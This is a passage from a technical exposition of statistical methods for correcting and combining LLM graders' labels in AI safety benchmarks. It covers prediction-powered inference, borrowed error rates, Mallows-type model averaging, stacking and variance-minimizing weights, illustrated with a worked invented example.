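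In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same human labels, and the estimate is unstable when there are very few. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a way to stabilize it, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. The paper also gives a rule of thumb, derived from simulations, that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Rounded to two decimals, ρ² is at least 0.4 for all three graders in the example. But ρ² depends on the system as well as the grader. If the graders' error rates stayed the same on a system with a 1% unsafe rate, ρ² would fall to 0.23 for A and 0.07 for C. Tuning λ would still keep C from widening the interval, but C would narrow it by only about 3%.

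*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), an audit of workplace evaluations, compared 33 grader set-ups with 4,501 workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. The graders' figure ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, depending on the set-up.

Human labels removed almost all of this bias. When Lyu and Thompson recalibrated the graders' scores and then applied a rectifier, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92 to 98% of the time. But these intervals were wider than the human-only ones at every number of labels they tried. With raw scores, the standard deviation of the untuned correction was up to 1.8 times that of the human-only estimate, while that of the tuned correction was 0.96 to 1.02 times.

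The formula above explains the result. Even after recalibration, the best grader explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings (ρ² = 0.085), which limits the reduction in the standard error to 4.3%. Each response had only one worker's rating, so some of the unexplained variance is probably disagreement among workers, which no grader could predict. Majority labels from three raters, as in AILuminate, should be more predictable. The audit contains no safety data, so it doesn't show that safety graders are this weak.

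The Chatbot Arena test gave a similar result. The correction removed the graders' bias, but the graders added no precision. Tuned intervals had close to the nominal coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide. Using only the 41 to 49 human votes in each labelled subset, the ordinary formula would have given intervals about 25 points wide.

### What the correction assumes

PPI makes no assumption about the grader's quality, but it needs a labelled subset that represents the responses being scored. A random draw is the simplest way to get one. Suppose an evaluator instead asks people to check only the responses that grader B flagged, because most of the unsafe ones are there. People would confirm 16 of the 24 flags, and the evaluator would lower B's score from 12.0% to 8.0%, which leaves out the unsafe responses that B passed.

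Using earlier human labels to choose which responses to label next also causes problems. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most PPI methods for AI evaluation assume these choices don't depend on earlier labels. Statisticians have developed versions for other sampling plans, but the evaluator has to know the plan and account for it.

The evaluator should also finish building the grader before using the labeled subset. A developer who has adjusted a grading prompt until it fits those 200 responses will find few errors on them, and the rectifier will be too small. In an extreme case described by Lyu and Thompson, fitting a recalibration curve to the labeled responses makes the rectifier on those responses exactly zero. They therefore fitted the curve on some of the labeled responses and measured the errors on others.

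Finally, the human labels have to be for outputs of the system being scored. This is the expensive condition, because every system on a leaderboard needs a new round of labeling.

### Corrections carried from one system to another

A rectifier estimated from one system's labels fails on another system if the unsafe rate differs, as in the example with grader C. Error rates can be reused if the grader catches the same share of unsafe responses (s) and flags the same share of safe ones (f) for both systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that PPI++ has the same requirement. With labels from another system, it is unbiased only if λ = 1/(s − f), which makes it identical to the error-rate correction.

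There are good reasons to doubt that error rates stay the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, construct a case with two systems that each give in to 50% of attacks. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet its expected scores are 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistake. Those figures determine the error rates, and the last row below shows what borrowing them would do:

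| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 50% | 50% |
| Unsafe responses caught | 76% | 90% |
| Safe responses flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Raw score | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the other system's error rates | 27% | 73% |

An evaluator who had people label only System 1's responses would report 50% for System 1 and 73% for System 2. The correction would widen the false difference between the systems from 14 points to 23, and the use of human labels would make it look more credible.

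The numbers are invented, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar real case. Claude 2.1, an older model, had a distinctive safe behavior that both a rule-based grader and one built on GPT-4 often misclassified as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. The researchers suspect that grader errors also differ between attack methods. Attacks that use strings of nonsense characters may produce garbled responses, which common graders tend to count as successful attacks. A correction based on one attack method may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same system.

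Fiedler derives the size of the error. In the notation used here, it is

bias = [ θ Δs + (1 − θ) Δf ] / (s − f)

where s and f are the borrowed rates, and Δs and Δf are the amounts by which the new system's rates exceed them. Safe systems have a small θ, so almost all of the bias comes from false alarms. If grader C flags just one percentage point more of a new system's safe responses, a system with a true rate of 1% gets a corrected score of about 2.3%.

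Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a borrowed correction. First, Youden's index, J = s − f, should not be small for either system. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Second, the difference in J between the systems, ΔJ, should be close to zero.

He tested these checks on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using the answer key in place of human labels. Graders read a model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct one. On the biology test questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw scores from the grader Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with error rates from Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The checks clearly flagged the problem, since J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

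The ΔJ check failed on mathematics questions. The two models were within 0.3 points of each other and the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the borrowed correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The same check fails more clearly in the constructed safety case, where J is 0.60 for both systems, so ΔJ is exactly zero, but the borrowed correction is off by 23 points. Comparing s and f separately would expose the problem, and Fiedler's reporting checklist asks for both rates. He treats J and ΔJ as warning signs and does not think a good result justifies sharing a correction.

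PPI++ with labels from each model's own answers did better in both subjects. In mathematics it estimated that Gemma was 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. In biology it correctly estimated that Gemma was ahead, but it put the lead at 14.9 points, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly missed the true lead of 4.8. A second automated grader gave nearly the same estimate, so the most likely cause is an unlucky draw of labeled questions. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty.

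Checking whether a grader's error rates carry over to a new system requires human labels on that system's responses. An evaluator who has those labels can use them directly in PPI++, so borrowing error rates saves money mainly when the same grader scores the same few systems repeatedly.

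## How are graders weighted by estimated prediction risk?

PPI++ can use an average of several graders' labels in place of one grader's, so an evaluator who has graders A, B and C doesn't need to choose between them, but does need to decide how much weight to give each. The weights can be based on prediction risk, the expected squared difference between a label, or an average of labels, and the human reference label. For one grader that labels responses 0 or 1, this is the share it mislabels, which in the labelled subset is 0.05 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.09 for C. The risk of an average also depends on whether the graders mislabel the same responses.

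Most of the theory comes from econometrics, where the candidates are regression models instead of graders. Model averaging takes a weighted average of the candidates instead of choosing one.

### Hansen's Mallows criterion

Suppose an economist wants to predict wages and can't decide between a model with three explanatory variables and one with ten. The small model may leave out an important variable, and the large one will partly fit the noise in the data. In *Least Squares Model Averaging*, Hansen (2007) proposed taking a weighted average of the candidate models' predictions and gave a rule for choosing the weights.

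It would not work to choose the weights whose average prediction comes closest to the data. Adding variables never worsens a model's fit to the data that produced it, so all the weight would go to the largest model. Hansen therefore adds a penalty, which the statistician Colin Mallows had used in 1973 to choose a single model:

C(w) = Σ(Yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ(w))² + 2σ²k(w)

Here Yᵢ is an observed outcome, μ̂ᵢ(w) is the weighted average of the models' predictions for it, σ² is the variance of the noise, and k(w) is the weighted average number of coefficients in the models.

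The factor of 2σ² per coefficient comes from a short calculation. Each outcome is a true mean plus noise, Yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, and a good set of weights makes the squared error around the true means, L(w) = Σ(μ̂ᵢ(w) − μᵢ)², as small as possible. Nobody observes μᵢ, so the criterion has to start from the squared error around the outcomes. That error is larger than L(w) by nσ² on average, because the outcomes contain noise. It is also too small by 2σ² for every coefficient, because least squares has pulled the predictions towards that same noise. The penalty cancels the second difference, which leaves

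E[C(w)] = E[L(w)] + nσ²

The criterion is thus an unbiased estimate of the risk, up to a constant that is the same for all weights. The weights that minimize C(w) are therefore a reasonable estimate of the ones that minimize the risk. Hansen requires the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to one, and standard software finds the minimum quickly.

With the right weights, an average is nearly always better than its best member. Take two models, where the larger has d more coefficients and a squared bias that is lower by b. The best weight on the smaller model is

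1 / (1 + b/(dσ²))

If three extra coefficients remove a squared bias of 6σ², the smaller model should still get a third of the weight. Its weight is never zero and equals one only if the extra coefficients remove no bias.

The improvement from averaging can be small, though. *Model Selection and Averaging* (Cui and Yang, 2026) compares the best single model with the best average in a sequence of models that each add the next most important variable. Let t be the squared size of a variable's effect and v the variance of its estimate. That effect adds min(t, v) to the risk of the best single model and tv/(t + v) to the risk of the best average. Averaging therefore halves the effect's contribution when t = v, but reduces it by only 9% when one is ten times the other. It helps mainly when a large part of the risk comes from effects about as large as the noise, where including or omitting the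 variable gives similar risk. These figures assume the best possible weights and leave out the added risk from estimating them.

Hansen proved that the estimated weights are asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of their squared error to that of the best weights approaches one as the sample grows. His proof restricts the weights to a fixed grid, such as multiples of 1/N. It also assumes that the lowest achievable risk grows without limit, which rules out cases where one of the finite models is exactly right. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 observations, his method had a lower risk than its competitors in most cases, but weighting based on the Bayesian information criterion did better in small, noisy samples.

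The theory also assumes that the noise has the same variance for every observation, and Hansen notes that the optimality result fails without this assumption. Safety labels break it. If people would call a response unsafe with probability p, the label's variance is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for a response that is almost certainly safe and 0.25 for one that divides people evenly.

### PUMA: averaging over models, tuning factors and algorithms

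Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Linear Regression*, combine Hansen's approach with PPI++. Their method, Prediction-powered Unified Model Averaging (PUMA), is meant for a researcher who has outcomes for a few observations and explanatory variables for many. Machine-learning algorithms predict the missing outcomes. The researcher then has to choose the variables for the regression, the tuning factor λ that sets how much the predictions count, and the algorithm. PUMA averages over all three choices:

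1. List every combination. Five sets of variables, five values of λ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and two algorithms make 50 candidates. Only 45 are distinct, because the algorithm makes no difference when λ is 0.
2. Fit each candidate. Its coefficients minimize the squared error on the labeled observations, plus λ times a correction. The correction is the squared error against the algorithm's predictions on the unlabeled observations, minus the same error on the labeled ones. This is the rectifier in regression form, and the solution is an explicit formula.
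3. Choose the weights, again nonnegative and summing to one, that minimize C(w) = Σ(Yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ(w))² + 2σ² trace P(w). The sum runs over the labeled observations. P(w) is the matrix that turns their outcomes into fitted values, and its trace plays the role of k(w). An estimate of σ² comes from the largest regression, fitted to the labeled data alone.
4. Average the candidates' coefficients with these weights. The result is still a linear regression, so each coefficient keeps its usual interpretation.

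The algorithms' predictions need no separate penalty because the algorithms were finished before the researcher saw the labeled outcomes, so their predictions are unrelated to the noise in those outcomes. The expected value of C(w) is the risk plus nσ², as with Hansen's criterion.

Xu and colleagues prove the same kind of optimality. The squared error with PUMA's weights, divided by the lowest squared error any weights could achieve, converges to one as the number of labeled observations grows. A second theorem extends this to new observations under stronger conditions. Both theorems again require the lowest achievable risk to grow without limit. They concern prediction accuracy. Confidence intervals are harder to get because estimating the weights makes the averaged coefficients non-normally distributed, even in large samples.

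Xu and colleagues simulated 50 or 100 observations with outcomes and 500 without, and imitated the algorithms by adding noise and a constant bias to the true means. Over 500 repetitions, PUMA predicted new observations more accurately than the alternatives in most settings. Giving all candidates equal weight did much worse, especially when the outcomes contained little noise. The main exception was when only 50 observations had outcomes, the outcomes were noisy and the algorithms were accurate. In that case, fixing λ at 1 was better than estimating how far to trust the predictions.

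The real data are counts of homeless people in Los Angeles County from 2004–2005. Surveyors visited 265 of 1,810 ordinary areas. Two algorithms, XGBoost and a random forest, learned to predict the count from data on 244 other areas with many homeless people. Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the 265 visited areas at random, fitted each method on one part and tested it on the other. The figures below are excess errors, meaning a method's error minus that of the most accurate of twelve methods on the same split, averaged over 500 splits with half of the areas in each part.

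| Method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| PUMA | 0.380 |
| PUMA with XGBoost only | 0.385 |
| PUMA with the random forest only | 0.385 |
| Model averaging without any algorithm (λ = 0) | 0.419 |
| Equal weights on all candidates | 0.475 |
| One candidate, chosen by the Akaike information criterion | 0.500 |
| PUMA with λ fixed at 1 | 1.258 |

For an evaluator with several graders, the relevant comparison is between two algorithms and one, which shows the smallest gain in the table. The second algorithm lowered the excess error by 0.005 and mattered far less than choosing λ well. Total error is larger than excess error, so total error fell by less than 1.3%. The standard errors are about 0.05, but they overstate the uncertainty of the comparison because all methods were tested on the same splits. PUMA also beat the XGBoost version at each of the seven other split ratios, by 0.004 to 0.006, but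 those results come from the same 265 areas, so they add little independent evidence.

None of this evidence involves language models. Xu and colleagues leave their use in PUMA to future work.

### Why the criterion fails for a plain benchmark score

A safety score is a simple mean, which is equivalent to a regression with only an intercept. This regression predicts the same number for every response, the estimated unsafe rate. Applying PUMA's formulas to this case shows that its criterion can't be used to weight graders.

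Write Ȳ for the human rate in the labelled subset. With only an intercept, the explicit formula for each candidate reduces to the PPI++ estimate, which is Ȳ plus λ times the difference between the grader's scores on the other responses and on the labelled subset. The matrix P is also very simple. All its entries are 1/n, whichever grader and λ the candidate uses, so its trace is always 1 and the penalty is always 2σ². Every candidate predicts a constant, so the weighted average is a constant too, θ(w), and the criterion becomes

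C(w) = Σ(Yᵢ − θ(w))² + 2σ² = Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)² + n(Ȳ − θ(w))² + 2σ²

Only the middle term depends on the weights. It is never negative, and it is zero when θ(w) equals the human-only mean Ȳ. The criterion is therefore smallest when the weighted estimate is the same as the estimate without graders.

In the invented evaluation, the corrected scores with λ = 1 are 11.5% for A, 11.0% for B and 10.5% for C, and the human-only rate is 11.0%. The middle term is 200 × 0.005² = 0.005 for both A and C, so they tie even though C mislabels 18 responses and A only 10. The term is zero for B, because B happened to flag exactly 12% of both sets of responses. B and an equal mixture of the three graders therefore both tie with using no grader. Changing the size of the penalty, as *Mallows-type model averaging* (2025) considers for regression models, would not help, because the penalty would still be the same for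 every candidate.

The algebra is consistent with the theory behind PUMA. The criterion estimates how well a method predicts the means of the labeled observations, and the best single number for predicting 200 responses is their average. But the evaluator wants the unsafe rate for all responses of this kind, and the 200 are only a sample. A grader is useful because its scores show how the 200 differ from the rest. The PPI++ estimate includes this information as the term multiplied by λ, and the criterion counts any such adjustment as an error.

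The optimality theorem does not guarantee good weights either. If some responses are more likely than others to get an unsafe label, the squared error of any constant prediction grows in proportion to n. The choice of weights changes this error only by a bounded amount, so the ratio in the theorem converges to one for all weights, good or bad. If every response had the same chance of an unsafe label, the lowest achievable risk would not grow, and the theorem would not apply.

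### Weights from the graders' errors

The solution is to choose weights so that the weighted average of the graders' labels predicts the human label of each response, rather than the mean human label across all responses. For example, if graders A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a response that only B and C flag gets a predicted label of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Write eᵢⱼ for grader j's error on response i, the human label minus the grader's. If the weights sum to one, the error of the average is the average of the errors:

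Yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼgᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼeᵢⱼ

Squaring this and averaging over the labelled subset gives the estimated prediction risk,

w′Gw = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖGⱼₖ

where Gⱼₖ is the average product of the errors of graders j and k. Each grader's own risk is on the diagonal of G. The other entries are large when two graders make the same mistakes on the same responses, zero when they never err together, and negative when they tend to err in opposite directions. In the example, G is

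| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

B and C make the same mistake on 12 of the 200 responses, which gives the entry of 0.06. A shares only six mistakes with either of them.

This is a special case of Hansen's criterion. He shows that the fit to the data can be written as a quadratic form in the models' residuals, then adds a penalty for coefficients. A grader built before anyone collected the human labels has no coefficients fitted to them, so its penalty is zero and the criterion is n × w′Gw. The Mallows approach can therefore rank graders, as long as the aim is to predict individual labels.

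Choosing weights by squared error on data that the candidates have not seen is called stacking, and goes back to Wolpert (1992) and Breiman (1996). Hansen and Racine (2012), in *Jackknife model averaging*, developed a closely related method for regressions whose noise varies between observations, as it does for safety labels. They choose the weights by jackknife cross-validation, leaving out each observation in turn, refitting the models to the others, and measuring the prediction errors on the observation left out. Wan, Fang and Jiang (2025), in *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation*, instead split the data into equal groups, leave out one group at a time, and choose the weights with the lowest total error on the groups left out.

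Finished graders don't need refitting because none of the labeled responses were used to build them, so the evaluator can compute G directly. If a developer had tuned a grader on some of the 200 responses, the developer would have to rebuild it without each group in turn, or the evaluator would need fresh labels.

Minimizing w′Gw in the example gives weights of 0.65 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.09 for C:

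| Rule | Weights for A, B, C | Risk on the 200 responses | Leave-one-out risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Inverse of each grader's own risk | 0.44, 0.31, 0.24 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Stacking | 0.65, 0.26, 0.09 | 0.043 | 0.046 |

Equal weighting is no better here than using A alone, because the other graders' extra mistakes offset the benefit of adding their labels. Stacking lowers the risk by 14%, to 0.043. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the evaluator used the same 200 responses to choose the weights and to measure their risk. The last column avoids this by recomputing the weights without each response before predicting its label, and the reduction falls to about 8%. Most of the remaining risk comes from six responses on which all three graders make the same mistake, which contribute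 0.03 whatever the weights.

The weights are rough. If four of the 164 responses that people and all the graders called safe had instead been unsafe ones that only A missed, A's weight would have dropped from 0.65 to 0.48. The risk is less sensitive, since leaving C out and giving A two-thirds of the weight and B one-third also gives 0.043.

The best weights also depend on the system under test. If the true unsafe rate were 1% and the graders kept the same patterns of misses and false alarms, most mistakes would be false alarms. Grader A, which has the fewest false alarms, should then get about 95% of the weight and C almost none. Weights estimated on one system can therefore be poor for a much safer one.

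A low prediction risk doesn't make the average unbiased. With the stacking weights, the panel's score on the 1,800 responses is 10.0%. On the labelled subset, its score is 1.3 points below the human rate, so the corrected score is 11.3%. Averaging the three graders' corrected scores with the same weights gives the same answer. Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* that correcting before or after averaging gives the same result for means, but not for estimates in general. They instead choose weights that make the confidence interval as narrow as possible.

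### Why each grader's own risk is not enough

Weighting each grader by the inverse of its estimated risk ignores the mistakes that graders share. These weights would be the best possible if the off-diagonal entries of G were all zero. In the example, weights proportional to 1/0.05, 1/0.07 and 1/0.09 give C a weight of 0.24, compared with 0.09 under stacking. C's risk is not much higher than B's, but 12 of C's 18 mistakes are also B's, so giving both graders substantial weight counts the same mistakes twice.

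In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) show that this overlap matters for real graders. They had 32 language models label three sets of language-inference questions, and a different panel of models classify 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. For an equally weighted panel, their measure of error has the same quadratic form as w′Gw, but uses the share of people choosing each label instead of a single human label. They started with the five or seven most accurate graders on each dataset and tried replacing up to two of them. In all eight cases, some replacement made the majority vote more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and brought the panel's labels closer to the human distribution.

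The graders that left these panels ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, while their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong graders were redundant because they made many of the same mistakes. Weights based only on accuracy would have favored them. The gains in accuracy are small, though, and Li, Yu and Li present them mainly as proof that better panels exist. An evaluator would still need enough human labels to find a better panel.

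### What fitted weights gain in practice

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared several ways of combining seven graders, six of them small open models and the seventh DeepSeek V4 Flash. Three of their datasets ask which of two responses is better, and SummEval asks for a rating of a summary. They fitted each rule on 300 to 800 human labels, recalibrated its output and measured the squared error on other responses, repeating this over 30 random splits:

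| Rule | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single grader | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Equal weights | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| Weights from each grader's accuracy | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Stacking by squared error | 0.023 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.231 |

Stacking made a large difference only on LLMBar, a test of whether graders can tell which response follows the instructions. The equally weighted panel did barely better than guessing there. Its error was 0.245, and because each pair appears in both orders, always predicting 50% would give 0.25. Adding DeepSeek to the panel lowered the error of a different combining rule from 0.226 to 0.204, so DeepSeek was probably much better at this task than the other graders, but equal weighting gives it only a seventh of the weight. Weighting graders by accuracy achieved most of the improvement,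 and stacking added a little more.

On RewardBench and Arena100K, the three ways of weighting differ by no more than 0.002, which is about the size of the standard errors. On SummEval, stacking was slightly better than equal weights and accuracy weights were slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues' version of stacking uses ridge regression, so unlike the version above, it doesn't require the weights to be positive or to sum to one. Some of its advantage on LLMBar may come from negative weights on graders that are often wrong.

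Their main question was whether to use a joint table instead of weights. A joint table estimates a separate human rate for each pattern of graders' labels, so it can use combinations that no weighted average can. For instance, it might record that people usually call a response unsafe when A and C flag it but B does not. But each extra grader multiplies the number of patterns. Seven graders with two possible labels can produce 128 patterns, many of which will have few or no human labels.

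On the four datasets, weighting and similar simple rules had a lower error than tables in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Tables did clearly better in simulations where the correct label depended on an interaction between six graders and there were many labels. A table can also work for a very small panel. In the invented evaluation, only five patterns occur, and a table's leave-one-out risk is 0.045, about the same as stacking's.

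The study's one test on safety data used 300 human-labeled responses from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get around models' safeguards. With all seven graders and 96 labels for fitting the table, 21% of new responses had a pattern not seen in the fitting data. The rule that did best used 4.5 graders on average. Zhu and colleagues ran this test only with joint tables, so it shows how quickly a table runs out of labels but not whether stacking beats equal weights for safety graders.

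Estimating weights takes fewer labels than estimating a table, but it still adds risk. Zhu and colleagues give an upper bound on this extra risk that is proportional to √(K/n) for K graders and n labels, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels. They also compared a simple default with a free search over panels, panel sizes and combining rules when labels are scarce. The default was accuracy weights for the paired comparisons and stacking for the summary ratings. With 64 labels, the free search had a higher error than the default on all four datasets. On RewardBench, the default's error was 0.025 and the free search's was 0.032, which is about the same as the best single grader's error with 800 labels.

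## Should the weights make the interval as narrow as possible instead?

Stacking gave grader A about 65% of the weight because the resulting average best predicts individual human labels. But estimating the unsafe rate doesn't require good individual predictions. The rectifier removes the average's bias anyway, so an evaluator could instead choose the weights that minimize the corrected score's variance.

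### The weights with the smallest variance

Give grader j a weight βⱼ and replace the single grader in the PPI++ estimate with a weighted sum:

estimate = human rate in the labelled subset + Σⱼ βⱼ × (grader j's score on the other responses − grader j's score on the labelled subset)

Each bracket compares one grader's scores on two random sets of responses, so its expected value is zero even if the grader is biased. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any weights fixed in advance, and the weights don't have to sum to one.

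Write S for the covariance matrix of the graders' labels and c for the list of their covariances with the human labels. The variance of the estimate is

Var = Var(Y)/n − 2β′c/n + β′Sβ (1/n + 1/N)

The second term is the benefit of graders whose labels move with the human ones, and the third is the sampling error that the graders bring with them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = N/(N + n) × S⁻¹c

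and a minimum variance of

Var(Y)/n × [ 1 − R² N/(N + n) ]

S⁻¹c is the list of slopes from an ordinary regression of the human labels on the graders' labels, and R² is the share of variance in the human labels that the regression explains. With one grader, R² is the ρ² of PPI++. The factor N/(N + n), which is 0.9 in the invented evaluation, shrinks the weights because the graders' scores on the 1,800 other responses are only estimates.

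The covariances in the labelled subset are:

| | A | B | C | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0736 | 0.0604 | 0.0672 | 0.0612 |
| B | 0.0604 | 0.1056 | 0.1008 | 0.0668 |
| C | 0.0672 | 0.1008 | 0.1344 | 0.0724 |

C has the largest covariance with the human labels, but it also varies the most, and its scores largely repeat B's. The regression slopes are 0.57 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.08 for C, with an R² of 0.57. After shrinking, the weights are 0.51, 0.20 and 0.08.

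| Rule | Weights for A, B, C | Corrected score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0, 0, 0 | 11.0% | 2.21 points | 6.7 to 15.3% |
| Grader A, tuned | 0.75, 0, 0 | 11.4% | 1.62 points | 8.2 to 14.5% |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 11.0% | 1.72 points | 7.6 to 14.4% |
| Equal weights, tuned | 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 | 11.0% | 1.60 points | 7.9 to 14.1% |
| Lowest prediction risk (stacking) | 0.65, 0.26, 0.09 | 11.3% | 1.60 points | 8.2 to 14.4% |
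| Lowest variance | 0.51, 0.20, 0.08 | 11.2% | 1.54 points | 8.2 to 14.2% |

The lowest-variance weights improve on stacking by 0.06 points, almost entirely because they sum to 0.79 instead of one. Their proportions are nearly the same as stacking's, and multiplying the stacked average by a tuned λ of 0.79 also gives 1.54. An evaluator who has already computed stacking weights would gain almost nothing here by replacing them, but should still tune λ. Using three graders also helps only modestly, since A alone reaches 1.62.

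### When the two aims part

Prediction risk is the variance of the average's errors plus the square of their mean. The correction removes the mean error, so only the variance affects the interval. In the example, the squared mean error is about 0.0002 out of a risk of 0.043, which is why the two sets of weights are so similar.

The two aims give very different weights when a grader is biased but tracks the human labels closely. Suppose a fourth grader, D, scores every response that people label unsafe at 0.7 and every response they label safe at 0.3. Its prediction risk is 0.09, as high as C's. If the evaluator combines only A and D, stacking puts 68% of the weight on A, and the standard error is 1.43 points. The lowest-variance rule gives A no weight and D a weight of 2.25, which makes up for the narrow range of D's scores. The standard error falls to 0.70 points, the same as if people had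 labeled all 2,000 responses.

No real grader is as good as D, but graders that report probabilities or ratings can easily rank responses correctly but score them on the wrong scale. The difference is smaller with plain safe and unsafe labels, because a grader that flags too much also correlates less with human labels.

Stacking is still the better choice when nobody will correct the average afterwards. For example, an evaluator who wants to list the responses that probably broke the policy needs good individual predictions, and a sum that gives D a weight of 2.25 would be very inaccurate without the correction.

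### Gu, Kong and Xia: never worse than the best grader, given enough labels

Statisticians have proposed at least three methods for combining several predictors in PPI. The method in *Prediction-powered Inference by Mixture of Experts* (Gu, Kong and Xia, 2026) is the closest to the derivation above. Its basic version uses the regression slopes without shrinking them, and a refinement includes the sampling error from the unlabeled data.

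Their main guarantee is that the best possible weights leave no more error variance than PPI with the best single predictor. This holds because PPI with one predictor is the special case in which that predictor has a weight of one and the others have zero. For the same reason, adding a predictor to the panel cannot increase the minimum error variance. An evaluator would not have to know beforehand which grader is best.

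The guarantee holds for the best possible weights, but an evaluator has only estimates of them. Gu and colleagues prove that estimating K weights from n labels biases the result by at most order K² log n / n and, when unlabeled data are plentiful, changes the coverage by at most order K² log n / √n. The theorem requires n to be much larger than K⁴(log n)², which is about 2,300 for three graders and 200 labels. It therefore gives little assurance at this scale, though the method may still work well. The proof also assumes that the predictors are not too strongly correlated, because otherwise many different sets of weights fit about equally well and the estimated weights become unstable.

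In simulations with 500 labels and six predictors of very different quality, the method's intervals for a mean were 2% narrower than those from the best single predictor, chosen in hindsight, and 18 to 19% narrower than those from a plain average. They were about a fifth as wide as intervals that used no predictor. Coverage was 94.0%, which is consistent with 95% given 500 repeats. It was slightly low at some smaller sample sizes, which Gu and colleagues attribute to fitting the weights on the same labels. The method can also widen intervals for other quantities. In one logistic regression, its intervals were 72% wider than those that used only the labeled data. The predictors were standard regression and machine-learning models, and none was a grader of AI responses.

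### Multi-Source PPI: weights that sum to one

In Multi-Source PPI, Li and colleagues also minimize the interval's width, but they require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. One weight belongs to the human-only estimate, so the graders' weights can sum to less than one. The lowest-variance weights in the example satisfy this rule, with the remaining 0.21 on the human-only estimate. D's weight of 2.25 would break the rule, so an evaluator would have to rescale D's scores first.

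Li and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, coverage approaches the nominal level and the interval becomes as narrow as the best permitted weights would make it. Their proof assumes a separate, independent set of unlabeled data for each predictor. Graders on a safety benchmark normally read the same responses, so their scores share sampling error. Ignoring this shared error would make the standard error in the example about 2.5% too small, and the gap would be larger with fewer unlabeled responses.

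The separate datasets also explain much of the reported gain. In the simplest simulation, with 5,000 labeled observations and three other datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 each, the interval for a mean was 39% narrower than with the labels alone. The weights were roughly proportional to dataset size, and equal weights made the intervals only 4% wider. Most of the improvement came from pooling more data, which three graders reading the same 1,800 responses cannot provide.

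Equal weights did much worse when the datasets differed from the population of interest. Li and colleagues shifted the explanatory variables in each dataset by a different amount and corrected for the shift by reweighting, which made some sources very noisy. Compared with ignoring all three sources, equal weights made the interval slightly wider, while the fitted weights still made it about a quarter narrower.

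The real-data application estimates how many middle-aged Americans have high body fat. Body scans gave reference labels for 529 men and 584 women, and three published formulas predicted body fat for people in other surveys. For women, the standard error was 2.06 points with the scans alone, 1.69 with optimized weights, 1.71 with the best single source and a tuned λ, and 1.74 with equal weights. The results for men were similar, so a good single source gave nearly all of the reduction in both groups.

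### Multiple-PPI: which graders to pay for

So far every grader has labeled every response. But strong graders can cost many times more than weak ones, so an evaluator with a fixed budget may get a narrower interval by buying many labels from a weak grader. Suppose a label from A costs ten times as much as one from C, and both have already labeled the 200 responses that have human labels. If the budget buys 200 more labels from A or 2,000 more from C, C gives the smaller tuned standard error, 1.77 points compared with 1.90 for A. With ten times the budget, A gives the smaller one, 1.61 points compared with 1.72 for C.

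Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, treat this as a single optimization. Their method, MultiPPI, considers every subset of graders that could read a response together. It chooses how many responses each subset reads and what weight each grader gets, so as to minimize the variance while staying unbiased and within the budget. One possible solution is a cascade:

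estimate = mean(Y − λg₁) over the labelled subset + mean(λg₁ − λ′g₂) over a middle-sized set + mean(λ′g₂) over a large set

Here the cheap grader g₂ reads the most responses, the expensive grader g₁ corrects it on fewer, and people correct g₁ on fewer still.

If the covariances are known, no other method that respects the budget has a smaller worst-case squared error over all distributions with those covariances. This holds even for nonlinear and biased methods. With estimated covariances, Cowen-Breen and colleagues bound the extra error by

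4σ²/γ × (error in the covariance matrix)

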